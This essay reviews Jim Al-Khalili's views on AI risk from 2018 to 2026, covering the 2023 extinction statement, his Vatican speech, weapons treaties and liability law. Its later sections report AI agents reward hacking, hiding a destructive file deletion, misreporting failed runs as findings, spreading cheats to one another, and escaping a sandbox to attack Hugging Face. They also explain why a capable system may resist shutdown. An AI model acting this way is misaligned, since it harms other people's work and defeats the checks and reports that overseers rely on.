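# Jim Al-Khalili on AI since 2023: control and regulation before extinction

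## His 2018 warnings and the extinction debate of 2023

Jim Al-Khalili (born 1962) is a British theoretical physicist, author and broadcaster. He worked for most of his career at the University of Surrey, first on nuclear reactions and later also on quantum biology. Since 2011 he has presented *The Life Scientific*, BBC Radio 4's series of interviews with scientists, and in 2018–19 he was president of the British Science Association, a charity that tries to bring science to a wider public. He is not an AI researcher. He hosted a Royal Society panel on AI in October 2018, where specialists such as the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Neil Lawrence took the public's questions, according to the University of Edinburgh's *You & AI (Royal Society Panel)*. His opinion carries weight because he reaches listeners and viewers whom few AI researchers reach, and because in 2018 he held an office concerned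 with the public's relationship to new technology.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A takeover scenario is a future in which AI systems escape human control and gain power over people. A takeover is one way an existential catastrophe could happen, but people could also cause one by using AI as a tool. Takeover scenarios usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

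### The briefing of September 2018

Al-Khalili gave his best-known warning about AI on 5 September 2018, at a London press briefing a week before the British Science Festival in Hull. He was previewing his presidential address, and he also gave the Financial Times an interview on the same theme.

He complained first about speed. AI was seeing a level of interest, investment and progress that "many people, including myself, feel is happening too fast", as Knapton (2018) reported for the Telegraph in *Artificial Intelligence is greater concern than climate change or terrorism*. Knapton's paraphrase was that AI was moving too fast for proper scrutiny and regulation, and Al-Khalili's own later writing supports this. In *We're a global leader in AI* (2019), an article for the British government's industrial strategy blog, he denied wanting to slow technological progress, asked for a quicker and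 better public debate, and said Britain must not give up its lead. In Nesta's *Jim Al-Khalili*, an interview with the innovation foundation that spring, he reasoned that nobody can stop the advances, so the task is to prepare for them with regulation and transparency. But slowing a technology down is an obvious remedy when it develops faster than regulators can respond, and he set that remedy aside with very little argument.

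He was more careful about jobs than most people were in 2018. He expected losses to fall mainly on workers in low-skilled roles and so widen inequality, but he pointed out that there was little research on how the effects would vary across the country. He told the Financial Times, in an interview reprinted by Payments Industry Intelligence as *Use of artificial intelligence set to face public backlash*, that earlier technological revolutions had not produced mass unemployment, but that there was no guarantee AI would do the same. He wanted the government to spend heavily on skills and training.

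Al-Khalili asked what would stop terrorists from hacking into power grids, transport systems, banks or military installations controlled by AI, if Russian hackers could meddle in the 2016 American election. The comparison is loose, since that meddling worked largely through stolen e-mails and social media, not by taking over infrastructure. But his worry does not depend on the comparison. The more a country hands over to automatic control, the more an intruder can break at once. The danger in this scenario comes from people attacking AI systems.

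Al-Khalili presented his remaining claims, about companies, transparency and a public backlash, as steps in one process. First, the public takes fright at AI, as it did at genetically modified (GM) crops around the turn of the millennium. AI then becomes a "poison chalice" for politicians, as the Jersey Evening Post quoted him, and slides down their list of priorities. Regulation comes too late. Public services fail to use the technology to its full potential, which adds to inequality, while private business carries on regardless. The process ends, in the interview that Payments Industry Intelligence reprinted, with AI "in the hands of a few increasingly powerful private technology companies", and jobs, equality and transparency suffer. This outcome is usually called concentration of control, meaning that a few companies or states decide how powerful AI is built and used.

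His 2018 warning about the companies was conditional. He said a handful of firms would end up with AI if the public turned away and if academics, government and industry failed to act together. His precedent, the backlash against GM crops, supports his fear of a public backlash better than his fear that companies would then go unregulated. Katherine Mathieson, then chief executive of his own association, wrote in the British Science Association's *Shifting perceptions?* (2018) that the GM backlash had led to bans across Europe. That slightly overstates the history, but public alarm did bring tighter rules, and the companies lost ground. Alarm about AI might work the other way round, because a firm needs no field or planting licence to put software on a phone, and most people had already let Siri and Alexa into their homes. Al-Khalili did not give these reasons in the reported remarks, and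 the step from backlash to unregulated companies is the weakest in his argument.

As a remedy, he called for transparency, meaning that the public and officials should know where AI is used, how it works and who answers for it. He wanted AI in the school curriculum, a change he compared to "shifting a giant tanker in the middle of the ocean". He also wanted public education to dispel myths, including the evil machines of film and television, according to The Irish Times' *AI may face public backlash, warns British Science Association*.

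### "Greater threat than climate change"

Some coverage of the briefing emphasised the danger of AI. Knapton's story opened by describing AI as a greater *concern* for Britain's future than climate change, terrorism or antibiotic resistance. The line beneath the headline of Computing's *UK must avoid 'fear-driven backlash' in artificial intelligence* described it as a greater *threat*. By 9 September the story had reached the US in TheBlaze's *Incoming president of British Science Association claims AI bigger threat than terrorism* (2018), which credited the Telegraph, although the Telegraph's headline had used only the word "concern". Other outlets led with the opposite worry, that people would be too frightened of AI, as in ITPro's *AI revolution at risk of 'fear-driven public backlash'* and Laursen's *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (2018).

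Several of these reports quote the same remarks, in which Al-Khalili did not rank threats. He said that until a couple of years earlier he might have named climate change, terrorism, antimicrobial resistance, pandemics or world poverty as the most pressing conversation about the future. Now he was certain that it was AI, because AI would "dominate what happens with all of these other issues for better or for worse". He made the same point in his Hull address, saying in the passage the British Science Association printed afterwards that AI would "dominate and dictate how we manage many pressing issues".

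That is a claim about AI's influence rather than its danger. By Al-Khalili's reasoning, AI could come first on the agenda even if it did only good, provided it did enough, and he told Nesta in 2019 that, with the right ethical regulations, it could help with problems from climate change to health. There would be a strong case for holding AI back if it were simply a worse threat than climate change, but if it will decide how well people cope with climate change, holding it back would mean losing some of its help, and it makes more sense to argue about who controls it and under what rules.

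The reporters had some basis for the alarm in their stories. Al-Khalili had said that progress was too fast and that the government must protect society from "potential threats and risks". It is fair to call this "concern", but not to say he presented AI as a "threat" to be compared with terrorism. The difference matters when comparing his 2018 views with his later ones, because TheBlaze's headline suggests that he thought AI the worst danger of all and then calmed down, but he did not describe AI that way at the briefing.

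### *The Joy of AI* and the killer machines

The evening before the briefing, BBC Four had shown Al-Khalili's documentary *The Joy of AI*. Knowledge Network's *The Joy of AI*, a Canadian broadcaster's blurb, describes the film as an optimistic look at the subject that explains why AI should not scare us. He also recorded a podcast to go with the film. Science Focus' *Jim Al-Khalili* describes the podcast as explaining why we "probably shouldn't be afraid" of AI destroying humanity. He gave the same BBC magazine a written interview.

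The interview, Science Focus' *Exploring Artificial Intelligence with Jim Al-Khalili*, is the clearest record of what he thought about machine takeover at the time. He described a scenario in which machines grow smarter at an increasing pace, reach AGI, become self-aware and decide that they do not need humans, like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. But he said that an AI could recognise a dog in a photograph without any concept of what a dog is, and that conscious machines were "many decades away". People who work in AI, he said, were much more optimistic that they could build in sufficient safeguards, and even machines more intelligent than their makers "would still be in our control".

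He then said people should instead be nervous that AI was still very dumb, and that "potentially dumb but powerful people will control it" for bad reasons. He ended his 2019 article for the government with the same thought, that the concern should be the humans who control the technology and not the technology itself. One would expect an upbeat piece on a government blog promoting an industrial strategy, but he had already made the point more bluntly to a popular science magazine.

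He took machine intelligence seriously. In the same interview he described a move an AI had made in the board game Go, which looked silly when it was played but proved brilliant many moves later. He called it real innovation that the machine's builders had not expected. He remained confident that AI could be controlled, but he based this largely on the optimism of specialists and did not explain how the safeguards would work.

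### The extinction statement of May 2023

Less than five years later, many of the specialists said something different. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Six months earlier, ChatGPT had made people familiar with large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and they proposed no policy. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts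 shared that concern.

More than 350 researchers and business leaders signed the statement at the outset. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Al-Khalili had said in 2018, without qualification, that people who work in AI were optimists on this point, and that was no longer accurate. Signatories could still be somewhat optimistic, since people may call a risk a priority because they think it can be reduced, and the heads of three leading laboratories continued to build AI after signing.

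British experts disagreed at once. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments gathered for journalists, shows that they differed partly over the burden of proof. Nello Cristianini, professor of AI at Bath, complained that the signatories had named no scenario that could kill eight billion people, and thought they should supply one. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College put the burden on the other side. He knew of no compelling reason why a computer could not do whatever a brain does, and argued that unless someone can prove that superintelligent machines could not eliminate humanity, prudence requires treating them as a threat. Cristianini's request was reasonable, since the statement placed the risk from AI beside nuclear war. Thomas's rule, taken alone, would justify treating almost anything as a threat if nobody could prove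 it harmless, and his argument depends mostly on his premise about computers and brains.

The other dispute was about which risks of AI deserved attention. Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, saw no existential threat "or any evidence for one", and wanted regulation of the inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing, justice and job interviews. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute suspected technology companies of using talk of dangerous machines as a distraction, because it takes the blame off the people who make them. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz feared for democracy, and thought serious harm from AI "more stupid than smart" was much more likely than extinction by AGI. Al-Khalili had expressed a similar view to *Science Focus*. None of the three critics showed that concern about extinction was drawing effort away from present harms.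 Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had asked in the press release for work on both, and named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

Several of the others do not fit either camp. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London agreed that the risk of extinction should be discussed and mitigated, but gave the highest priority to misuse by people: fake content, job losses without retraining, and power concentrating in a few big technology companies. Her comment is the closest of all to Al-Khalili's 2018 list. Tony Cohn of Leeds expected AGI eventually but not soon, partly because language models could not reliably make complex plans. That assessment of early 2023 systems is now out of date, but his conclusion that it was already time to start planning for much more powerful AI has held up better.

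Two colleagues from Al-Khalili's university also commented. Andrew Rogoyski thought the threat could be real but expected it to take the form of economic shock or mass deception, well short of a *Terminator* war. Oscar Mendez Maldonado read the statement as a warning about misuse, such as using drug-discovery software to make chemical weapons or robotic navigation for weapons targeting. The second example is relevant to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The one-sentence statement doesn't mention any of this, but its wording is open enough for someone to sign it with misuse in mind.

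Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, signed the statement but worried less about "some super-intelligent 'takeover'" than about over-reliance on large interconnected systems. He explained this to the Daily Mail, whose front page that week was about AI wiping out humanity, and Humphrys quotes his remarks at length in a column for the pollster YouGov. Rees said hidden bugs could make these systems malfunction, repairs could be hard, and a failure of power grids or the internet could cascade into "catastrophic societal breakdown". This is very nearly Al-Khalili's 2018 warning about power grids, with bugs in place of hackers. Durrani (2023) observed in *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science* that Rees concluded AI needs regulation.

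The Center's page of signatories lists Rees and other British-based physicists, including Ian Shipsey and Andrew Briggs of Oxford. Al-Khalili is not among the names displayed there, but that is weak evidence of his view. He may have refused to sign, agreed but never got round to it, or never been asked. Even a signature would leave his view of takeover open, as Rees's example shows. The evidence for Al-Khalili's view has to come from what he has said since, most fully in a speech at the Vatican in February 2024.

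## Why he thinks machine takeover is a distant matter

In February 2024 Al-Khalili spoke in Rome to the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that has traditionally dealt with abortion and euthanasia. Its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, had widened its work to new technology, and that month its general assembly took up the theme "Human: Meanings and Challenges", as Tulloch reported in *Vatican hosts conference on technological progress and human identity* (2024). Al-Khalili's speech was about whether AI changes what it means to be human, and he gave his reasons for thinking machine takeover distant only in passing, at various points in the speech.

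The University of Surrey's *Does science need to redefine the nature of humanity* (2024) is the text Al-Khalili prepared, dated 8 February. On 12 February he gave journalists a shorter version, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the General Assembly* (2024). The shorter version keeps his concessions about the dangers of AI but omits nearly all his reasoning about ChatGPT and AGI.

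### ChatGPT, AGI and consciousness

Al-Khalili blamed Hollywood, and media outlets that know fear sells, for the idea that machines will take over the world. He called superintelligent machines, which would far surpass human abilities, "something for the future". He said that nobody, not even the specialists, knew when AGI would arrive, and that the immediate risks were more mundane. But if nobody knows, AGI could also arrive soon, so he needed a reason to think that existing systems were nowhere near it, and he looked for one in ChatGPT.

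Al-Khalili said that ChatGPT had no understanding of its own words and was "no more self-aware than a virus", although users get the sense that it understands them and it might even pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. If a user breaks off a conversation and goes on holiday for a week, he said, ChatGPT does not wonder when the user will be back. When he asked ChatGPT whether it was self-aware, it answered no. He called this honest but added that no thinking had gone into the answer, in which case the answer is not evidence either way. The holiday example is better, because the program does nothing between messages, but it leaves open whether the system understands a question while it is working on the reply.

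He took the same view of Q*, a rumoured successor that he expected within the year. Q* would add reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Programs trained this way had beaten grandmasters within hours of being given the rules of a game. Even so, he said, Q* would not be "thinking" in the way people understand it.

He then argued that experts who say language models learn and reason leave out "what defines true sentience", which for him includes value and morality as well as logic. He cited the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner, who divides human intelligence into several kinds, including logical-mathematical, spatial, linguistic and interpersonal. In his view, more powerful algorithms alone would not produce human-level AI. A true AGI would also need something like emotions, and people would need to understand consciousness better. *Humanity in the age of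 AI* (2024), a University of Surrey news item about the speech, makes that understanding a condition for developing AGI. The prepared text of the speech is vaguer, and he may have meant only that people need this understanding to recognise a conscious machine. Either way, he thought the world was "still a long way from AGI".

The argument is weakest where it moves from intelligence to sentience. Al-Khalili defined AGI in the usual way, by the tasks it can perform. Comforting a patient is a human task, so an AGI would need what Gardner calls interpersonal intelligence, but it might comfort the patient well by predicting what they feel, without feeling anything itself. (Psychologists have also disputed Gardner's theory for decades, partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.) Al-Khalili mentioned the view that an AGI might only behave as if it were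 conscious, which philosophers call being a "zombie", and the view that AGI requires real consciousness, but he did not choose between them. If the zombie view is right, ChatGPT's lack of consciousness does not show how far off AGI is.

### What he concedes

Al-Khalili is a physicalist but not a reductionist. He thinks everything that exists, including consciousness, is physical, but that consciousness emerges from the complex working of the brain. Nobody could predict it by studying single neurons, just as nobody could predict the wetness of water from one molecule. He compared consciousness to a dimmer switch, with levels descending from dogs to mice, spiders and flies. He concluded that it could appear gradually in a machine as its processing grows more complex. He saw no reason why people could not one day create life artificially, and he asked what ultimate difference would then remain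 between us and machines.

These premises are hard to reconcile with his confidence about timing. If consciousness emerges from complexity in a way that nobody can predict from the parts, engineers might produce some of it without understanding or noticing it. Something similar had already happened with the Go program he had admired since 2018. He said that Go relies mostly on intuition, and the program's builders made it win without first having a theory of intuition.

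He also expected more of AI than many sceptics do. He said human intelligence, intuition and creativity "will likely one day be replicated in AIs". He denied only that an AI would ever think or feel like a human, because being human also depends on physical surroundings, relationships, shared culture and memories. This difference would not prevent a takeover, since a machine that thinks unlike people might still outwit them.

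He said there were "many challenges, and potentially even existential threats, that we need to confront". He did not say what the threats were, how likely they were, or whether they would come from machines or from people using machines. He probably meant threats to survival, since he presented them as worse than challenges, and Paglia told journalists at the same event that humanity could now drive itself extinct, including through emerging technologies. But the speech was about identity, and two sentences later he said that conscious machines should not give us an identity crisis, so "existential" could also refer to people's sense of who they are.

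Al-Khalili wanted people to prepare for true machine intelligence and consciousness "just as we should prepare" for the discovery of life beyond Earth. The comparison suggests he thought such machines were a distant prospect. But it is a poor guide to policy because, unlike alien life, AGI is something several companies are trying to build.

Journalists reported his remarks differently. Tulloch left out the existential threats and reported his assurance that AI had not made us any less human. *Creative power must be used responsibly, pope tells academy* (Glatz, 2024) included the threats but ended with a sentence that is in neither written version of his remarks: "AI should not be seen as a threat." This comes straight after Al-Khalili's list of what makes us human, so he probably meant a threat to human identity. The sentence is weak evidence that he dismissed existential risk, and his phrase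 about existential threats is also weak evidence that he had come to agree with the 2023 extinction statement.

### The forecast and the AI of late 2026

Al-Khalili gave no date, so only AGI itself could refute "a long way", but his expectations of AI progress can still be tested. He said that "over the next few decades" AI technologies would aim to reproduce and even surpass human abilities such as reasoning, planning, creativity and intuition. In mathematics this took less than three years. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, but the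 dispute means the solution may not be the best example of machine originality. A clearer example came in November, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

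Progress was as quick on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reported a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He also quoted the academic Ethan Mollick's description of Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

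Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, has measured what AI does poorly by giving models its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. An earlier round, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*, shows more clearly what goes wrong. The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed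 judgement.

However, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. If a test drops tasks once AI masters them, AI will keep falling short on it, however fast it improves. Freelance work shows the trend better. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare AI's work on real projects, from architecture to video, with a paid professional's. The best system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5, an older model than Fable 5.2, later reached 15.8%, a roughly sixfold rise that still leaves about five projects in six below the professional's standard.

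By his own definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026. The models lacked judgement at Epoch, which is close to what he said stronger algorithms would not supply. But AI went from the ChatGPT of early 2024 to Navier–Stokes without anyone first working out what consciousness is. It is hard to see why the remaining progress towards AGI should depend on that, and "a long way" now seems to overstate the distance.

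### Danger without consciousness

Even if no machine becomes conscious for many decades, one could still escape human control before then. Al-Khalili never explicitly denies this, and he accepts that unconscious machines can be deadly in human hands, as with the autonomous weapons he also discussed in Rome. But in the takeover story he told in 2018, self-awareness came first, and in 2024 he argued that AGI was far off because AI lacked understanding, feeling and self-awareness. Someone who accepts his account will naturally conclude that takeover is not a near danger without machine consciousness.

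Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2023 statement, argues against that conclusion in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), saying that what matters is a machine's competence. He describes someone inspecting a program and predicting that, once it runs, it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the prediction, because the program will do what its code makes it do in either case.

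A capable AI system becomes dangerous when its goal is badly specified. Designers can't list everything people care about, so the objective they give a system leaves much of it out. The system finds an effective way to reach the objective as written, and may ruin whatever the designers omitted. Almost any objective is also easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a system that plans well enough will tend to prevent its own shutdown. It doesn't need to fear death to do this, just as a chess program doesn't need feelings about winning to beat people.

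None of this means the danger is near. Avoiding a shutdown takes far more ability than misreading an instruction, and Al-Khalili could say that machines will lack that ability for a long time. His argument would then depend on what AI can do and how reliably it does what people meant, and no longer on whether it has an inner life.

Agents that cheat are a good example because the fault is common and measurable. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system passes the check on a task but defeats the task's purpose. Reinforcement learning, the method Al-Khalili mentioned in connection with Q*, can encourage this, since training rewards whatever passes the check. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose task was to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was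 still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free up the space, but nobody had spelled out that it should preserve other people's work, which a human colleague would have taken for granted.

That case comes from a test by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lists reward hacking under loss of control, one of its catastrophic risks. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for another model that scored 4.1%, but they cannot explain a gap between 1% and 60%. Britain's AI Security Institute had found cheating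 in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks that summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them did not admit it when asked.

### Cheating as a fault in a product

Al-Khalili has a good reply. In the speech he asked whether accidents with autonomous systems should count as mechanical failures, and he could now say yes. A car with bad brakes can kill people even though it isn't conscious, and governments regulate brakes without a theory of machine takeover. Gray Swan's figures support this view. Some companies' models cheat in under 1% of runs and others' in more than half, so companies can evidently reduce cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. A regulator could set a maximum rate, require independent tests before sale and make the company pay for any damage.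 The two strongest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are also among those that cheat least, which suggests that cheating doesn't simply increase with ability.

One difficulty with treating cheating in this way is measuring it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheats, and so plants loopholes in the tasks whose use a program can detect. This gives a regulator a more reliable count, but only of cheating that uses the planted loopholes. Efroni also expects cheating to matter more as agents become more capable and autonomous. This could be true even if cheating becomes less frequent, because a rare cheat by an agent that runs a power grid could do more harm than frequent cheating on office work.

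Another difficulty is that cheating, unlike bad brakes in cars, can spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, roughly as a product inspector would, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Testing agents one at a time, as a regulator might test cars, would miss much of this.

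The hardest case for the reply is an incident in July 2026, which Faisal also describes. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept them offline and apart. They got out, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. This was nowhere near a takeover, but the agents did escape their confinement in pursuit of a test score, so it would be odd to say that the danger depends on self-awareness.

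The reply can still hold if ordinary regulation means the kind that governs airliners and nuclear reactors, whose makers must show, before anyone runs the machine, that a failure will stay contained. For most consumer goods, officials order a recall only after a fault appears, which works only while people can still get the product back. Stricter rules might well suit Al-Khalili, who has worried since 2018 that regulation will come too late. But a government that adopted them would be treating loss of control as a hazard of AI already on sale, and in Rome he had treated it as a problem for the future.

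## Who controls AI, and the rules he asks for

Al-Khalili's requests to governments rest on a premise he repeated in Rome, that "technology in itself is neither good nor evil" and what matters is how people choose to use it. He saw AI as no different. If he is right, the way to prevent harm is to make rules for the people who decide how AI is used.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg agreed in 1986 that technology is neither good nor bad, but added that it is not neutral either. A design makes some uses easy and others difficult. Software that recognises faces can find a lost child, but it also makes it far easier to follow everyone in a city. Al-Khalili partly agrees, since he also said that people in power will always want to explore what a technology can do, and "not always for good". His premise fits poorly with agents that cheat on their tasks, because nobody chose to make them cheat. It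 works better where a person or an organisation decided to use a system, as in most of his examples.

### What he has said since May 2023

The speech in Rome is the main record. After a joke about the *Terminator* films, he said that "we do need to be more measured about the risks of AI". This was the closest he came there to calling existential scenarios overstated, but he was complaining about tone, and he accepted in the same speech that existential threats are possible.

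In 2026 he was promoting a book about time, and AI came up only in passing. *One day we might be able to rule time travel out* (Maskell, 2026), an interview for the Camden New Journal, quotes him on young people who borrow money to study and then wonder about "taking a job that will be done by AI anyway". He felt sorry for them. In 2018 he had worried about low-skilled workers, but here he was talking about graduates. AI does not come up in *Science Communication, Humanism, and Time* (Jacobsen), a long interview from after his retirement in 2024. The Observer also interviewed him in August 2026, and he appeared at the Oxford Union that October, but he had little reason to set out a position on AI when he had a new book on time.

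He has said more about AI as a radio host, but the opinions there are mostly his guests'. In 2023 he interviewed the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge for the 300th episode of *The Life Scientific*. According to the BBC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the programme, Wooldridge said nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario in which AI was an existential risk. Wooldridge also gave the example of a ChatGPT user who goes on holiday for a week, which Al-Khalili used in Rome the following February. Al-Khalili probably took the example from him, but did not repeat his dismissal of existential risk.

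Al-Khalili warned about a few powerful companies in 2018, as Computing and others reported, but he did not repeat the warning in his 2024 speech. When he spoke in Rome of "those in power", he was talking about weapons. The phrase "digital oligarchy" comes from a 2025 BBC Radio 4 episode, *Neil Lawrence on taking down the 'digital oligarchy'*. The idea is Lawrence's; he is the Cambridge professor of machine learning who had sat on Al-Khalili's Royal Society panel.

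### Weapons

Al-Khalili hoped that chemists and biologists would not want to make chemical or biological weapons, and noted that most countries have signed treaties against them. He said that most AI researchers likewise do not want to build AI-controlled weapons. He concluded that there was an "urgent need to be discussing international treaties" on military AI.

In the University of Surrey's news item, he called for treaties "akin to those for chemical or biological weapons". Those treaties are outright bans, so this is a stronger demand than the one in his prepared text, where he asked for discussion and did not say what a treaty should forbid. He also doubted in that text that anyone could stop all use of drones on the grounds that they can carry bombs, since people will soon expect them to deliver pizza. He may have gone further when he spoke.

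The chemical weapons treaty works partly because inspectors can visit factories and count stocks. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. Autonomous weapons would be even harder to check, because a drone's software determines whether it waits for an operator's approval before attacking, and an army could change that software overnight.

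For this reason, many proposals regulate how armies use the weapons as well as which ones they own. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those designed to attack people. It proposed limiting the targets, area and duration of operations with other autonomous weapons, and having a human supervisor able to step in. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy radar stations in an empty stretch of desert for one hour, and it hits a village. Under such rules, investigators could check whether the commander had kept to the limits. This suits Al-Khalili's premise, because the person who chose to launch the weapon must answer for that choice even though no human chooses each target.

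On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia, two of the strongest military powers, are among the countries most reluctant to accept binding rules, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Al-Khalili now has the talks he asked for in his text nearly three years earlier, but the treaty in the university's version is still a long way off.

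### Blame for accidents

He then asked who is to blame when AI goes wrong. If a surgical robot has learnt from experience, he said, its failure "cannot be attributed to any one person", and he said the same of driverless cars. This is in tension with his premise that harm comes from how people choose to use a technology, since someone should then have made the choice that led to the harm.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the difficulty by naming the responsible party in advance. A company that wants to put a self-driving car on the road must get it authorised and then answer for how it drives. Suppose such a car, driving itself, kills a cyclist. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car was driving, though still responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity would have ended if the car had signalled for that person to take over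 and allowed enough time. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation, and managers can face criminal charges if the company hid safety information. Separate inspectors investigate the cause of the crash without assigning blame. The cyclist's family claims from the car's insurer under a 2018 law and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

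This procedure doesn't require anyone to find out which engineer or which piece of training data caused the death. Al-Khalili's point about learning machines holds for moral blame, but a legislature can still decide who pays and who must fix the fault.

He also predicted that people would be far less forgiving of driverless cars, even if the cars prevented many more deaths than they caused. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads. If self-driving cars halved that number, hundreds would still die, and in many cases the public would have a company to blame. Meeting the legal standard would not guarantee that people accepted those deaths. The scheme is also largely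 untried. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

No such scheme covers the surgical robot. An injured patient could sue the hospital for negligence, but would have to show that somebody there had been careless. The patient could also sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not require proof of carelessness but gives the manufacturer a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. That defence seems to fit a robot that learned unsafe behaviour in its second year at the hospital. The patient's lawyers would reply that a tendency to learn unsafe behaviour was a defect from the start. A rule like the one for cars, under which an insurer pays the patient first and disputes liability afterwards, would spare the patient that argument.

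Al-Khalili did not propose a rule of this kind. In the prepared text of his speech, he said accidents raise "important legal issues" and "an interesting moral dilemma", and left his questions about the law open. But according to the University of Surrey, he stressed that the world needed to work faster on legal frameworks that keep pace with AI, a demand consistent with what he said in 2018.

### Knowing where AI is in use

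He was firmer that governments have a responsibility to understand what AI can and cannot do, which he said requires "an awareness of when and where this technology is being deployed". He was speaking of what officials should know, but transparency also requires that the public know what AI officials are using.

Britain has started to inform the public about its government's use of algorithms. Government policy requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or deals with them directly, explaining what the tool does and who is responsible for it. The requirement is not statutory, and departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

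The government has less complete information about how private companies use AI. Separate regulators supervise AI in medicine, finance and data protection under their existing powers, and none of them keeps a general list of where companies use it. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to look at legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The AI Security Institute, a government body, examines those models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Officials may learn a great deal this way as long as the companies keep cooperating, but a legal duty to cooperate would matter most when a company wanted to hide something.

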